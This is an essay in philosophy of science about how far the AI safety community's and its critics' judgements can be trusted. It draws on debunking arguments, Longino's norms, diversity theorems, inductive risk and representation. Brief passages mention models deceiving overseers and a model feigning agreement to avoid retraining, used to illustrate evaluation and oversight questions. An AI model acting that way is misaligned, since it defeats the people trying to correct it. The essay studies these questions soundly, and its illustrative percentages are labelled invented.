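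Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief itself or the arguments that led them to it. According to Vavova, White was suspicious of the stronger demand that people find independent proof of their own reliability, because it would lead them to doubt nearly everything. Under her principle, people need only respond to evidence that they are unreliable.

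Two equally able computer science students might join different groups, one an AI safety reading group and the other a lab that studies algorithmic discrimination. A few years later, each may think their own group works on the more urgent problem. If neither group seems better at training people, both students have Cohen's problem, and the student in the AI safety group can't escape it by pointing out how strong the arguments about extinction are.

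He might escape it with evidence about the groups themselves. Vavova suggests that if Harvard's leading opponent of the distinction had been very charismatic and his Oxford counterpart boring, Cohen could have suspected that the Harvard students were the ones unduly influenced. Similarly, the student could find out how often members of each group come to disagree with their teachers. If reading group members often did and laboratory members almost never did, he would have less reason to doubt his training.

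Often the student won't be able to find out. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls these "gray cases", in which learning about an influence is worrying but does not justify giving up the belief. Yarandi argues that the worry can still be a reason to act. The student could, for example, ask someone from the laboratory to look for holes in his favourite argument.

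### How much the community's agreement is worth

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that AI poses a serious danger of extinction, and then learns that the AI safety community agrees that it does. How much this should change the reader's estimate depends on how likely the community would be to agree even if there were no such danger.

The table covers 1,000 hypothetical worlds that look like ours to the reader, and the danger is real in 50 of them. It compares a community whose members mostly follow the evidence with one that recruits people who are already worried. The percentages are invented for illustration.

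| | Follows the evidence | Recruits the worried |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees when the danger is real | 60% (30 of 50 worlds) | 60% (30 of 50 worlds) |
| Agrees when it is not | 10% (95 of 950 worlds) | 50% (475 of 950 worlds) |
| How many times likelier agreement is if the danger is real | 6 | 1.2 |
| Chance of danger once the community agrees | 30 / 125 = 24% | 30 / 505 = about 6% |

Agreement in the first community nearly quintuples the reader's estimate, while agreement in the second barely changes it. A reader who can't tell which kind of community this is, and gives each an even chance, should average the two false-alarm rates to get 30%. Agreement is then twice as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, and the estimate rises to about 9.5%. This is well below 15%, the midpoint of the estimates for the two communities, because agreement is more likely to have come from a community that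 recruits people who are already worried.

Even in the second community, agreement does not lower the estimate below 5%. It could do so only if the community were more likely to agree when there was no danger than when there was. The objection about selection can therefore cancel most of the increase the agreement would have caused, but it gives nobody a reason to think AI is safer than they did before hearing from the community.

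Opinions about AI risk are better evidence when they come from people who didn't enter their field because of that risk. Hinton and Bengio spent decades in a profession that rewarded skill at building neural networks, so they can't have got there by fearing them. LeCun's opposing view is equally good evidence for the same reason. A survey of machine learning researchers in general would be less affected by this kind of selection than a survey of safety researchers, though it might lean the other way if people who think AI is dangerous avoid building it.

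The discount applies only to claims accepted on the community's word. If an experimenter reports that a model deceived the people overseeing it, the result is no weaker because he has feared AI since he was a teenager, since anyone with access to the model can repeat the experiment. A reader who has checked the arguments and experiments should rely mainly on them and give the researchers' agreement little extra weight, because that agreement rests partly on the same work.

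Selection can still affect which experiments a reader sees. A team might try 20 ways of provoking deception and publish the only one that worked. The paper could be accurate in every detail and yet make deception look far more common than it is. The remedy is to ask what else the team tried, which a reader can do without knowing anything about the team's background.

### Turning the test on the critics

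Kahane argues that people who debunk an opponent's belief by pointing to what influenced it should first rule out a similar influence on their own. The philosopher Peter Singer suggests that many people hold their views on abortion and euthanasia because Christianity dominated their society for two thousand years. But Kahane points out that Friedrich Nietzsche would have considered Singer's utilitarianism a product of the same religious heritage.

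Critics of AI safety have careers and incentives too. An institute that studies the present harms of AI needs donors who want to fund that work, just as Epoch AI needs Coefficient Giving. Researchers at an AI ethics conference who became convinced that extinction was more urgent would probably move to another field, so the agreement among those who stay is also partly a result of selection. Investors such as Andreessen, who call the fear overblown, stand to lose money if governments slow AI down.

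Professional training may influence both sides. A linguist who studies how people convey meaning may be inclined to see a chatbot as an imitation of talk, and so to doubt that it could ever pursue a goal. A computer scientist who has spent years writing programs that maximise a score may be inclined to see every AI system as a ruthless maximiser. Both have learned to notice something real, but they can't tell from their training alone how far it applies to the systems of the next decade.

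Discounting only one side's agreement can be enough to decide the outcome. Suppose the critics who consider the danger negligible agree with one another as firmly as the safety researchers do. At face value, their agreement is six times as likely if there is no danger as if there is. After a discount for selection, it is 1.2 times as likely. The table shows the final estimate of a reader who starts at 5% and hears from both communities, assuming that neither influenced the other.

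| | Critics at face value | Critics discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers at face value | 5% | 21% |
| Safety researchers discounted | 1% | 5% |

A reader who treats both communities alike stays at 5% and has to look at the arguments. Readers who discount only the side they distrust can reach 1% or 21% from the same evidence, and each may feel properly sceptical.

Treating the two sides alike means asking both the same questions, and the answers may differ. Agreement is better evidence in a community that keeps members who come to disagree with it than in one that loses them. What individuals give up can also matter. Coxon resigned from Anthropic before warning about extinction, and Gebru's job at Google ended in a dispute over a paper on the harms of language models. Money probably doesn't explain what either of them said, though both could still have absorbed their views from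 colleagues.

Neither side can run this test by introspection. Kishore reports Kelly's argument that introspection is a biased way to detect one's own biases, because people who try it tend to conclude that they have none. Yet Christensen (2018), in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, observes that people often have to judge their own performance. His example is someone who has just decided that a female candidate is slightly less qualified. An employer in that position could remove the names from the applications and have a colleague rank them again. AI researchers and the critics could both check themselves in a similar way, using the paired papers with opposite results.

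### Facts and values

How likely people are to lose control of AI is a question of fact, though nobody knows the answer yet, and how much future people count is a question of value. The claim that AI should be the world's top priority depends on both. One person may make it because she thinks the chance of extinction is 30%, even though she cares only about people alive today. Another may think the chance is 1% but make the same claim because he counts 10¹⁶ future people. Someone who hears them agree learns very little about how likely extinction is, and should ask each for a probability.

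A reader who gives less weight to a community's judgment can still check its factual claims against other evidence. Experiments and incidents can show whether the researchers were right, whatever first made them worry. Questions of fact are not completely separate from values, because how much evidence people should demand can depend on how bad a mistake would be, a problem philosophers call inductive risk. But a critic and a defender of the community who disagree about the value of future people can still agree on how often a model failed to follow its instructions.

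Debunking a value is harder. Kahane argues that it presupposes objectivism, the view that some things are valuable whatever anyone feels about them. A process can fail to track the truth only if there is a truth to track. Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, also describes evolutionary arguments of this kind as typically aimed at people who believe in such truths. If values come from people's own deepest concerns, a longtermist's concern for future generations can't be mistaken merely because it began in a wealthy suburb. Critics could still question the legitimacy of a few people imposing that concern on everyone else.

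If there are objective truths about value, debunking may undermine values more than factual beliefs. A person defending a value eventually runs out of reasons and has to appeal to intuition. If someone explains that intuition away, there may be no experiment that could support the value instead.

But most values have origins of this kind. The philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene suggests that we neglect distant children because our ancestors could never interact with people far away, and he thinks our indifference is uncomfortable to defend once we know this. Kahane replies that evolution also explains why we care about the children near us. The argument could therefore lead us to care about everyone or about no one.

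Derek Parfit noted that people often prefer a great pain in the distant future to a milder one soon, and that evolution easily explains this preference. Critics who trace longtermism to the tastes of a few wealthy transhumanists have to consider whether their own sense that distant generations matter less may have an equally unflattering origin.

Longtermists can't assume that being impartial protects their values from debunking. Kahane imagines a man who spends his days counting the blades of grass in his garden. A visitor tells him that his garden isn't special, so he should count all the grass in the world. This makes the project more consistent, but if counting grass is pointless, there is no reason to count more of it. Similarly, if evolution gives us no good reason to trust our concern for our own children, extending that concern to everyone who will ever live doesn't make it more trustworthy.

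Expertise counts for much less on values than on facts. An engineer who has inspected a dam knows better than the people living below it how likely it is to burst, and they would be foolish to ignore her because she grew up rich. But if the town can afford to repair the dam or build a hospital, but not both, the residents can't learn from her inspection how much each is worth to them.

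## What makes a community's judgement objective, and does AI safety meet the standard?

A researcher can guard against her own biases by hiding the names on applications or asking a colleague to look for holes in her argument. Neither precaution will catch an assumption that she and her colleague share. Some philosophers of science therefore ask how a community should organise itself so that its members can find one another's errors. The American philosopher Helen Longino gave one of the best-known answers.

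### Longino's four norms

Longino starts from the observation that data alone never settle which theory is right. For example, the data might show that two things rise and fall together, while the theory claims that one causes the other. Researchers need background assumptions to connect the data to the theory, so people with different assumptions can treat the same data as evidence for different theories.

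Suppose a language model reads that its developers will retrain it unless it claims to agree with them, and it then claims to agree. A researcher who assumes that models have their own aims will see deception, while one who assumes that models imitate their training text will see an imitation of stories about rebellious robots. A further experiment might show which researcher is right, but somebody has to doubt an assumption before anyone will design an experiment to test it.

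Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), sets out four norms for a community that wants criticism to expose such assumptions:

1. *Venues:* There are publicly recognised forums where people can criticise evidence, methods and assumptions.
2. *Uptake:* The community does more than tolerate dissent. Its beliefs change over time in response to criticism.
3. *Public standards:* Critics can appeal to standards that the community openly accepts. Outsiders may apply these standards too, and anyone may criticise them.
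4. *Equality of intellectual authority:* Agreement comes from a discussion that includes all relevant perspectives, and not from political or economic power or the exclusion of dissenters.

Longino later called the last norm "tempered" equality, because training and past record still count towards a person's authority. She writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) that every perspective starts with some capacity to contribute, but people can lose their equal standing if they fail to engage with criticism. The norm on standards also protects researchers, because they have to answer only the criticisms that bear on their community's goals.

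Like-minded people can usually correct one member's odd belief, because the others don't share it. They are much worse at noticing what they all take for granted. Longino argues that a community that meets her norms won't let an assumption dominate "simply by virtue of its commonality or invisibility". Someone who rejects a shared assumption forces the others to defend it, and if it survives, they will at least have given reasons for it. AI safety needs such people more than most fields do, because so many of its members studied similar subjects and read the same few books before they joined.

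Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, objects that Longino's objectivity amounts to agreement between people about standards that depend on their context. Freedman thinks Longino gives a good reason to want diverse scientists, but a political one that has little to do with finding the truth. A community could follow all four norms and still be wrong. But Longino treats observation and experiment as the firmest grounds for judging a theory, so a diverse committee can't make a failed prediction true by agreeing that it is. Her norms make errors easier to find, though they don't guarantee that anyone will find them, and that is already a reason to want critics who care only about the truth.

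### What a social position can teach

Longino wants many perspectives but doesn't rank them, whereas standpoint theorists think marginalised people can have an advantage in understanding some questions. In 1983 the political theorist Nancy Hartsock adapted Marx's idea that workers can understand an economy in ways its owners can't, because the owners' position keeps them from seeing how their profits harm other people. She argued that the work of feeding, cleaning and raising children gave women a similar advantage in understanding societies run by men. Such an advantage might arise for reasons that don't depend on Marxism. A live-in maid, for example, has to learn what her employers want and what makes them angry, while they can get by knowing very little about her.

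The philosopher Sandra Harding proposed that researchers begin with the lives of marginalised people when they choose their questions, and that they examine their own social position as critically as their data. She called this strong objectivity. Scientists usually try to keep their values from affecting how they test a hypothesis, but a value shared by a whole field may already have influenced which hypotheses anyone thought of testing. Researchers from any background can follow Harding's proposal. For example, a well-paid team studying software that detects benefit fraud could begin with a family whose payments had stopped, and ask how the family could find out why.

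Standpoint theorists hold that people achieve a standpoint by thinking about their position, often together. A driver for a delivery app who earns less than usual may blame a slow week. If 50 drivers compare their records and find that the app has cut everyone's rate, they learn something about the app that none of them knew from experience alone.

Critics say the theory is essentialist, meaning it assumes that all members of a group share some nature or experience. A lawyer in Lagos may have more in common with a lawyer in London than with a farmer in northern Ethiopia, and neither the Lagos lawyer nor the farmer can speak for all of Africa. If oppression automatically brought knowledge, it would also be hard to explain why oppressed people disagree about their own situation.

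Alison Wylie, a philosopher of archaeology, replied in 2003 that standpoint theory needs neither assumption. Women's position can affect what many of them see and hear even if they don't share an essence. It may give them an advantage on some questions, but not automatically, and somebody has to show that the advantage exists in each case. Wylie's version is easier to defend than the one its critics attack, but it doesn't support anyone's general claim to know more about AI.

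A mathematical model published by the philosopher Jingyi Wu in 2022 shows one way such an advantage could arise. In the model, a dominant group ignores the evidence that a marginalised group collects, while the marginalised group learns from everyone. The marginalised group then tends to do better at finding the truth because it has more evidence. This is slightly awkward for critics of AI safety, because in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's comparison, safety researchers ignored the other field a little less than it ignored them, even though safety researchers have far more money and are not considered marginalised.

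Lived experience helps with some questions about AI that people already use. A woman who lost her benefits because of an automated system may know that the appeals line rings for an hour and then cuts off, which no test of the model would reveal. It is much less clear how lived experience could help anyone judge whether a training method produces deceptive models. No social group has first-hand knowledge of this, and the evidence comes from experiments that take technical skill to interpret. Someone who grew up under a government that lied might be quick to suspect a deceptive model, but would suspect an honest one too.

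Many plans for controlling advanced AI rely on a person to check what the system does. A clerk who has to review 200 automated decisions in a morning knows whether she ever rejects one. Safety researchers who never ask people like her may overestimate how well this safeguard would work against a deceptive AI, so her experience is relevant to catastrophic risk as well as to present harms.

### Do diverse groups find better answers?

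Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, gave the case for diversity a mathematical form. In their model, a problem is a set of possible solutions of different value, one of which is the best. Each problem solver has a fixed method, which starts from any solution and either finds a better one or gets stuck. The members of a team take turns, each starting where the last one got stuck. The theorem also makes these assumptions:

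- Every solver gets stuck short of the best solution from at least one starting point.
- Wherever one solver gets stuck short of the best solution, another can find an improvement.
- One solver has a better average result than any other.
- Using the same method twice achieves no more than using it once.

Suppose four designs for a safeguard are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Ada's method turns either of the two worst designs into the best one but can't improve the design worth 3. Ben's method turns the design worth 3 into the best one but can't improve the two worst. Averaged over the four starting points, Ada ends with 3.75 points and Ben with 2.75. Two people with Ada's method would still average 3.75, because neither could improve the design worth 3. Ada and Ben together always reach 4, even though Ben's average is lower than Ada's.

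In the full theorem, both teams come from a huge pool containing many copies of each solver. A large enough random team outperforms the team of top performers because it will almost certainly include every kind of solver, while the top performers will all be copies of the best one.

Thompson, a mathematician, dismisses this result as trivial in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She found that the theorem is false as stated, and has to be repaired by assuming that no two solutions have the same value. Once repaired, it shows only that a group containing the best solver and all the others beats a group of clones of the best. For example, if 10,000 solvers came in six kinds, the best 50 might all be clones, while 50 picked at random would probably include every kind. Employers don't choose among clones, and Thompson remarks that ten people painting a house would be unlikely to all paint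 the same wall, as ten copies of one algorithm would.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which solvers searched 2,000 points arranged in a ring. Each solver had a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20, which allows 6,840 possible solvers. Ten random solvers did better as a team than the ten best. Thompson reproduced this result but attributed it to randomness, which often improves algorithms. Hong and Page measured diversity by counting the positions at which two solvers' lists differ. Thompson's random team scored 131 out of 135 on that measure, and her team of the best solvers scored 120. Teams she built to have the maximum score did worse than a typical random team.

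*Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) replies that the problem is how people measure diversity. Hankins, Muldoon and Schaefer (2023) write in *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* that most of the benefit in models like this one seems to come from how many different step lengths a team's members have between them, and that the order of the steps matters little. In the two teams that Thompson lists, the ten best solvers use only 10 of the 20 possible step lengths, while the ten random solvers use 19.

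Philosophers and mathematicians still disagree about the theorem. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* calls Thompson's criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, though it finds her discussion of randomness valuable. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) agrees with her and argues that a related theorem about democracy, if applied properly, would support giving more power to the knowledgeable. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates the simulations and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models can't reliably show when. That seems the safest reading, so nobody can cite the theorem as proof that a more diverse AI safety field would do better research.

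The University of Michigan's announcement of the study, *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, explains that diversity in the theorem means differences in how people represent and tackle a problem, not necessarily differences in race, gender, age or experience. These differences may go together, but the model doesn't show that they do. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* warns against confusing an even spread of different types with a group that matches the wider population. A laboratory could match the world's population by nationality and still hire only people who approach every problem as a machine learning engineer would.

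Hankins and colleagues point to another restrictive assumption, that team members agree how good a solution is once they see it. Engineers trying to stop a chatbot from giving out bomb-making instructions may well agree on this, but people trying to decide whether a contented world that never expands would be a catastrophe do not. Using more varied search methods won't settle their disagreement. Hankins and colleagues also allowed for team members misunderstanding one another, and diverse teams still tended to do better. But the benefit depended on how the team worked together, and arrangements that helped with one kind of problem made another kind harder.

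The value of diversity probably also depends on the task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reviews research which found that diversity matters more than individual ability when people estimate a quantity, but less on hard technical or mathematical problems. If the same holds for AI safety, diversity should help more with forecasting when AI will reach some capability than with proving how a training method behaves.

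### How much evidence is enough?

People who agree on every forecast may still disagree about whether to act. The philosopher Richard Rudner described this problem, known as inductive risk, in 1953. He argued that because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, a scientist who accepts one has to consider how bad it would be to be wrong.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to delay an AI system that may be dangerous, and a delay would remove the danger. If the system is harmless, the delay is a false alarm that causes a loss of F. If it is dangerous and the government does nothing, the missed danger causes a loss of M. When the probability of danger is p, the expected loss from delay is (1 − p)F and the expected loss from doing nothing is pM. Delay is better when (1 − p)F is less than pM, that is, when p is greater than F/(F + M).

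| Who is deciding | F | M | Delay if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who loses little from delay | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Someone who loses ten times as much from delay | 10 | 99 | About 9% |
| Someone who loses little but counts M as 1,000 times larger | 1 | 99,000 | About 0.001% |

The first row might describe a software engineer in California, and the second a mother in a district without a doctor, who hopes that AI will soon diagnose her children. If both believe that the probability of danger is 5%, the engineer should want the delay and the mother should oppose it, though neither is mistaken about AI. In the third row, counting future generations makes M far larger, so longtermists can favour strong measures on very little evidence.

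The formula overstates the case for delay because it assumes that a delay would work. If a delay had only a one in ten chance of removing the danger, the engineer's threshold would also rise to about 9%. Two people with the same F and M could therefore still disagree because one of them doubts that a delay would work.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the probability that a hypothesis is true and let others decide what to do. But Heather Douglas, whose work is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that researchers often can't reach that probability without making similar judgements along the way. Researchers who studied whether dioxins cause cancer had to decide how to classify borderline tissue samples and how to model the effect of the dose. Their choices affected whether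 they were more likely to raise a false alarm or miss a danger.

AI evaluators face the same difficulty when a transcript is ambiguous. If they count every suspicious answer as deception, they will raise false alarms, and if they count only confessions, they will miss real cases. An evaluator with a threshold of 1% has good reason to count ambiguous answers as deception, but the mother in the table may not want to rely on the result. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt argues that people who trust a scientific result are also trusting the researchers to have weighed the possible errors as they themselves would.

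Douglas would let values influence how much evidence researchers demand, but not serve as reasons to believe a claim. Her critics reply that these two roles are hard to tell apart, because the same decision could come from either. AI evaluators could avoid some of the problem by publishing the transcripts and reporting how many count as deceptive under a strict rule and under a generous one. Readers could then use the figure that fits how harmful each kind of error would be for them.

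### How AI safety treats criticism

AI safety does best on the first of Longino's norms. Anyone can post criticism on the effective altruists' forum, and funders have paid for it. In 2022 a contest there paid out about $120,000 for criticism of the movement. The next year, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) awarded $225,000 for essays that might change its views on AI. One winner argued that AI systems had less than a 1% chance of becoming deceptive by default. Few fields pay outsiders to argue that one of their main worries is unfounded. But these competitions reward people who already argue in terms of probabilities, and a benefits clerk or a labour historian would be unlikely to enter.

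Uptake is harder to judge. The best-documented case is the reception of *Democratising Risk*, a paper by Cremer and Kemp, who described their experience in a forum post in December 2021. More than 20 people had reviewed the paper, about half of them chosen because they were likely to be sceptical. The published version was the 28th. Some reviewers disagreed politely and improved the arguments. Others accused Cremer and Kemp of bad intentions, and the two say they lost friends, collaborators and mentors.

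According to the post, senior scholars privately warned Cremer and Kemp that criticising the movement's central figures could cost them and their institutions funding. The pair said they did not know whether these fears were justified. Some reviewers told them the community welcomed criticism, then tried to stop the paper from being published. Reviewers who identified more strongly with effective altruism tended to react worse. Several members thanked the pair in private but refused to be named.

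Funders replied quickly. William MacAskill apologised for what had happened and offered to pay for more in-depth criticism. Another grantmaker promised that the paper would not count against its authors, and a third commenter wrote that whoever had given the warning "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, which makes smaller grants, also offered money for critiques.

Other commenters thought the paper deserved its rough treatment. One complained that it covered too much and often asserted its case without arguing for it. It dismissed the idea of speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones without giving the arguments in favour, and said nothing about how a democracy could include future generations. The same commenter thought funders had a responsibility to limit the spread of wrong arguments that would do harm if believed, but admitted that funders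 would find it hard to tell bad criticism from criticism that merely contradicted their outlook. Several others rejected this responsibility and said that people should answer bad ideas with better ones.

Outsiders can't check much of this. The post doesn't identify the people who gave the warnings, and the commenter who criticised the paper also asked whether the threat to funding was "real or imagined". The public assurances don't settle the matter, because scholars can censor themselves without anyone threatening them. Better evidence would come from comparing what happened to the grants of people who published such criticism and those of similar people who didn't.

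Cremer and Kemp say that reviewers demanded an unusually high standard of proof from them, while the field had adopted other ideas with almost no peer-reviewed support. The test with paired papers would also work for this complaint about double standards, if one paper defended the field's usual approach and the other attacked it.

The criticism has changed little about how funding is structured. The post called for breaking up the large funders, making their decisions transparent and giving ordinary members more control over the money. Nearly five years later, one foundation still supplies most of the philanthropic money for AI safety, and it has reduced the number of people who must approve a grant. A community can reject a proposal for good reasons and still meet Longino's standard. But the commenters mostly discussed whether funders would punish critics, and said much less about whether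 so few people should control the money.

The field's public standards are uneven too. Transformer quotes researchers who compared studies of scheming with the ape-language research of 50 years ago, when trainers who hoped chimpanzees could use sign language read sentences into gestures that often copied the trainers' own. The researchers warned that people who worry about rogue AI may likewise read too much into a model's behaviour, and that a small, overlapping group writes most of the papers. They take the risk seriously and want stricter experiments. Their criticism is the sort Longino has in mind, because it appeals to a standard that safety researchers already accept.

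Standards inside companies may be uneven in the other direction. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company had "a much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. One anonymous account is weak evidence, but if it is accurate, OpenAI's published research probably makes AI look safer than the company's own researchers think it is, which is the opposite of what critics like Crawford suspected.

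AI safety is furthest from meeting Longino's last norm, which requires that agreement not result from economic power. Many of the field's organisations could not survive without their main funder. The people who check AI companies also tend to know the people who work there. Transformer reports that the founder and several researchers of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, came from leading AI companies, and that METR hired others from Coefficient Giving and similar organisations. Transformer found that people generally seemed to handle these conflicts of interest in good faith. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so it has at least paid for some criticism of its own circle.

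### Is the field too cut off from universities?

Transformer's wider complaint is that AI safety has built its own system for training researchers and publishing their work, and has lost some of the scrutiny and public trust that universities provide. One reader replied that most MATS fellows publish at a main conference, and that Britain's government institute for AI safety had offered academics £15 million in grants but could fund only half the projects it wanted to. Another called the criticism a few years out of date, because training programmes now advertise to people outside the established community. A reader who runs a safety programme agreed with the criticism and said that the field rushes ahead without checking its assumptions.

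Publishing at a conference exposes a paper to reviewers from outside the community, so the first reply is good if accurate. It applies less well to the arguments about extinction, which people rarely submit to machine learning conferences. Recruiting more widely helps only if the newcomers keep some of their old assumptions.

Some separation may even be useful. The philosopher Kevin Zollman has modelled scientists who share results through networks of different shapes. When everyone hears from everyone else, a few misleading early results can lead the whole community to abandon a correct theory. Communities whose members hear from only a few others take longer to agree but are more often right. Zollman suggests that doctors gave up too early on the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers because the rival theory, which blamed acid, spread so fast. Later researchers found the advantage disappears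 under other assumptions, such as a larger network.

AI safety benefited from this kind of separation in its early years. Most academics dismissed it as "very fringe", in Krueger's words, and its supporters might have had to abandon it if they had needed academics' approval. But the same model also suggests a risk within the field. Many of its members live in a few neighbourhoods, read the same forums and hear about new results within hours, so an early mistake could spread to nearly all of them.

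Universities don't meet Longino's norms very well either. A 2013 review of research on peer review found evidence of bias by gender, language, nationality and prestige, and evidence that reviewers favour conventional work. One of Transformer's readers doubted that academia would do better than AI safety in a fair comparison. The main advantage of academic review is that authors don't choose their reviewers, and AI safety could adopt that practice without the rest of the system.

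### Do the critics' fields do better?

Much AI ethics research goes through peer review at the field's own conferences, though the reviewers usually belong to the field. AI safety partly lacks such venues. AI ethics has also resisted economic power at least once. In 2021, its leading conference suspended Google's sponsorship after Gebru and a colleague lost their jobs at the company.

AI ethics has a mixed record on equal authority. It calls for marginalised voices more often than any other field, but Widder's interviews suggest that it doesn't always listen to them. It also has no well-known equivalent of the prizes that invite people to attack a funder's central beliefs. Nobody has published an account of dissent within AI ethics as detailed as Cremer and Kemp's, which might mean that dissenters are treated better there or that fewer people have tried to dissent.

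AI ethics does no better than AI safety on uptake of criticism, since papers in each field rarely engage with the other field's work. Critics who dismiss the danger of extinction without reading the experiments fall short of Longino's norms, and so do safety researchers who have never spoken to a data worker. Investors who dismiss the danger in manifestos are in a weaker position than either group, because manifestos don't go through peer review.

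A few people have begun to engage with the other side. One of Transformer's readers pointed to the close collaboration between the teams behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, and *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts that AI will change society slowly. The teams start from very different assumptions about how AI works, so each is well placed to notice what the other takes for granted. They could go further by agreeing in advance which results would count against each view.

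## Who may set priorities on everyone's behalf, and what has been done to widen participation?

Two rival teams may produce better forecasts if they agree in advance which results would count against them, but better forecasts do not give either team the right to decide what everyone else should do about the danger. The legitimacy claim is about that right, so it would still hold even if every warning from Berkeley were correct.

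Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, illustrate the problem with a Neal Stephenson novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. The weather improves in some countries, while others suffer more frequent and severe storms. Even if the billionaire's science is correct and more people gain than lose, a family whose home was damaged by a storm could reasonably ask who put him in charge.

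### What it means to represent someone

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin gave the classic account of representation in 1967. In descriptive representation, representatives resemble the people they represent, and in substantive representation, they act in those people's interests. A lawyer who has never picked fruit may win higher wages for fruit pickers, while a former fruit picker may neglect their interests once in office. Pitkin gave much more weight to what representatives do than to whom they resemble. She also discussed formal representation, in which people authorise someone to act for them and can later hold that person to account.

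AI safety researchers who say they are protecting humanity are claiming to represent its interests. They may be right, but humanity never authorised them and can't dismiss them. Recruiting more women or more Kenyans would make the field's membership more like the world's population, but it wouldn't give humanity the power to authorise or dismiss these researchers.

Representatives who resemble a group do not necessarily serve its interests better. In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, Mansbridge (1999) reports that New Hampshire had more women legislators in the early 1970s than any other American state, yet most of them did not see themselves as acting for women. The job paid $200 a year and attracted many older homemakers who had little desire for a political career.

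Mansbridge still thinks resemblance is worth having in four circumstances. In the first two, it improves discussion. When a group distrusts the people in power, its members communicate better with a representative who has had similar experiences. When a group's interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that nobody has fully worked them out, such a representative is more likely to notice how a proposal would affect the group. The other two concern a group's standing. If a society has long treated a group as unfit to rule, seeing its members in office can change that belief. If past discrimination has left them feeling that the political system isn't theirs, having representatives like themselves may help them feel part of it.

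On AI, many people's interests are uncrystallized. Political parties have argued about wages for over a century, but few people know what they would want if a machine could do their job and look after their mother. Distrust is also common. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and trains people to make videos about AI safety, challenges the field's members by asking, "how do you know how I feel?"

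Mansbridge separates discussing a decision from voting on it. When a committee discusses the design of surgical instruments, left-handed members can raise problems that right-handed members may not think of. When it votes, a right-handed politician who fears losing left-handers' support can represent them adequately. AI safety grantmakers don't face elections, so they lack the pressure that can make it unnecessary for members of a parliament to resemble the people they represent.

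Although one person could in principle bring a group's perspective into a discussion, Mansbridge argues that a lone member may hesitate to voice an unpopular view, can't sit on every subcommittee, and can't convey how much the group's members disagree. Her example is two Black members of Congress in the 1980s. One declined to support the Congressional Black Caucus's alternative budget because he chaired the House Budget Committee, and the other condemned the State Department for refusing the Palestinian leader Yasir Arafat a visa. Either man alone would have given a misleading picture of Black opinion.

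Choosing representatives by group also has drawbacks. Insisting that only women can represent women implies that all women share some essence and that women can't represent men. Voters may trust a representative who looks like them and stop checking what that person does. Mansbridge (2023) adds in *Contingent Yes Revisited* that who makes a good representative of this kind depends on the context.

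### Who gets into the room

In his 2022 book *Elite Capture*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò criticises the habit of letting a few people speak for an oppressed group by deferring to whoever in the room seems to belong to it. Schools, employers and immigration officials have already decided who could be in the room, and those they let in are usually among the better-off members of their group. Táíwò, whose parents came to the United States from Nigeria, counts himself among them.

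A safety institute that wants to hear from Africa will probably invite someone who has fluent English and a good degree and can afford to travel. That person may be an excellent researcher but know nothing about sorting violent videos for a couple of dollars an hour, and may have different interests from a content moderator in Nairobi who does that work and may never get a visa. This complicates a maxim of left-wing organisers, "center the most impacted". Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First defends the maxim to Transformer, arguing that these people will fight hardest.

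Táíwò would judge institutions by what they achieve for people who are absent from their discussions, though he does not conclude that they should invite nobody. Residents of Flint, Michigan, who worked with scientists to prove that their tap water contained lead, needed new pipes more than they needed anyone to honour their perspective.

The field's defenders also have a stronger case if the work is judged by its results. Most of the money for existential-risk work goes to organisations in rich countries, but the people paid to do the work aren't necessarily the ones who benefit most from it. Covid-19 pushed millions of people in poorer countries into extreme poverty. If researchers in Oxford had helped to prevent the pandemic, those people would have gained far more than the researchers.

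A critic can answer that the salaries are certain, while the benefit depends on whether the research works. Someone who thinks AI safety research is useless will see only well-off people receiving money that could have gone to poor people. The disagreement is then about the error claim. Even if the research protects the moderator in Nairobi, she had no say in spending the money that way.

### Should everyone affected have a say?

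The view that she should have had a part in it follows from the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. The principle applies especially clearly to decisions about extinction risk, which affects everyone. Fung and Gray trace the principle to a maxim in the law code of the Roman emperor Justinian, that all must approve what touches all.

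In 2007 the political theorist Robert Goodin argued that giving a vote to everyone a decision will affect is circular. A council considering a road can't know who will be affected until it has decided, because building the road affects different people from building nothing. But the decision depends partly on who votes. Goodin proposed including everyone whom any possible decision might affect. On most serious questions, this means giving everyone in the world a vote, at least through representatives.

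*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but that it leaves the principle unable to separate one electorate from another, which was its original purpose. This is less of a problem for decisions about extinction, where the electorate would include the whole world anyway.

A narrower principle gives a say only to those who are subject to a decision, as citizens are subject to their country's laws. It would leave out a Kenyan patient harmed by a model that a company released under American law. *Enfranchising all subjected* (2024) finds serious problems with this principle too, and concludes that the all-affected principle must supplement it.

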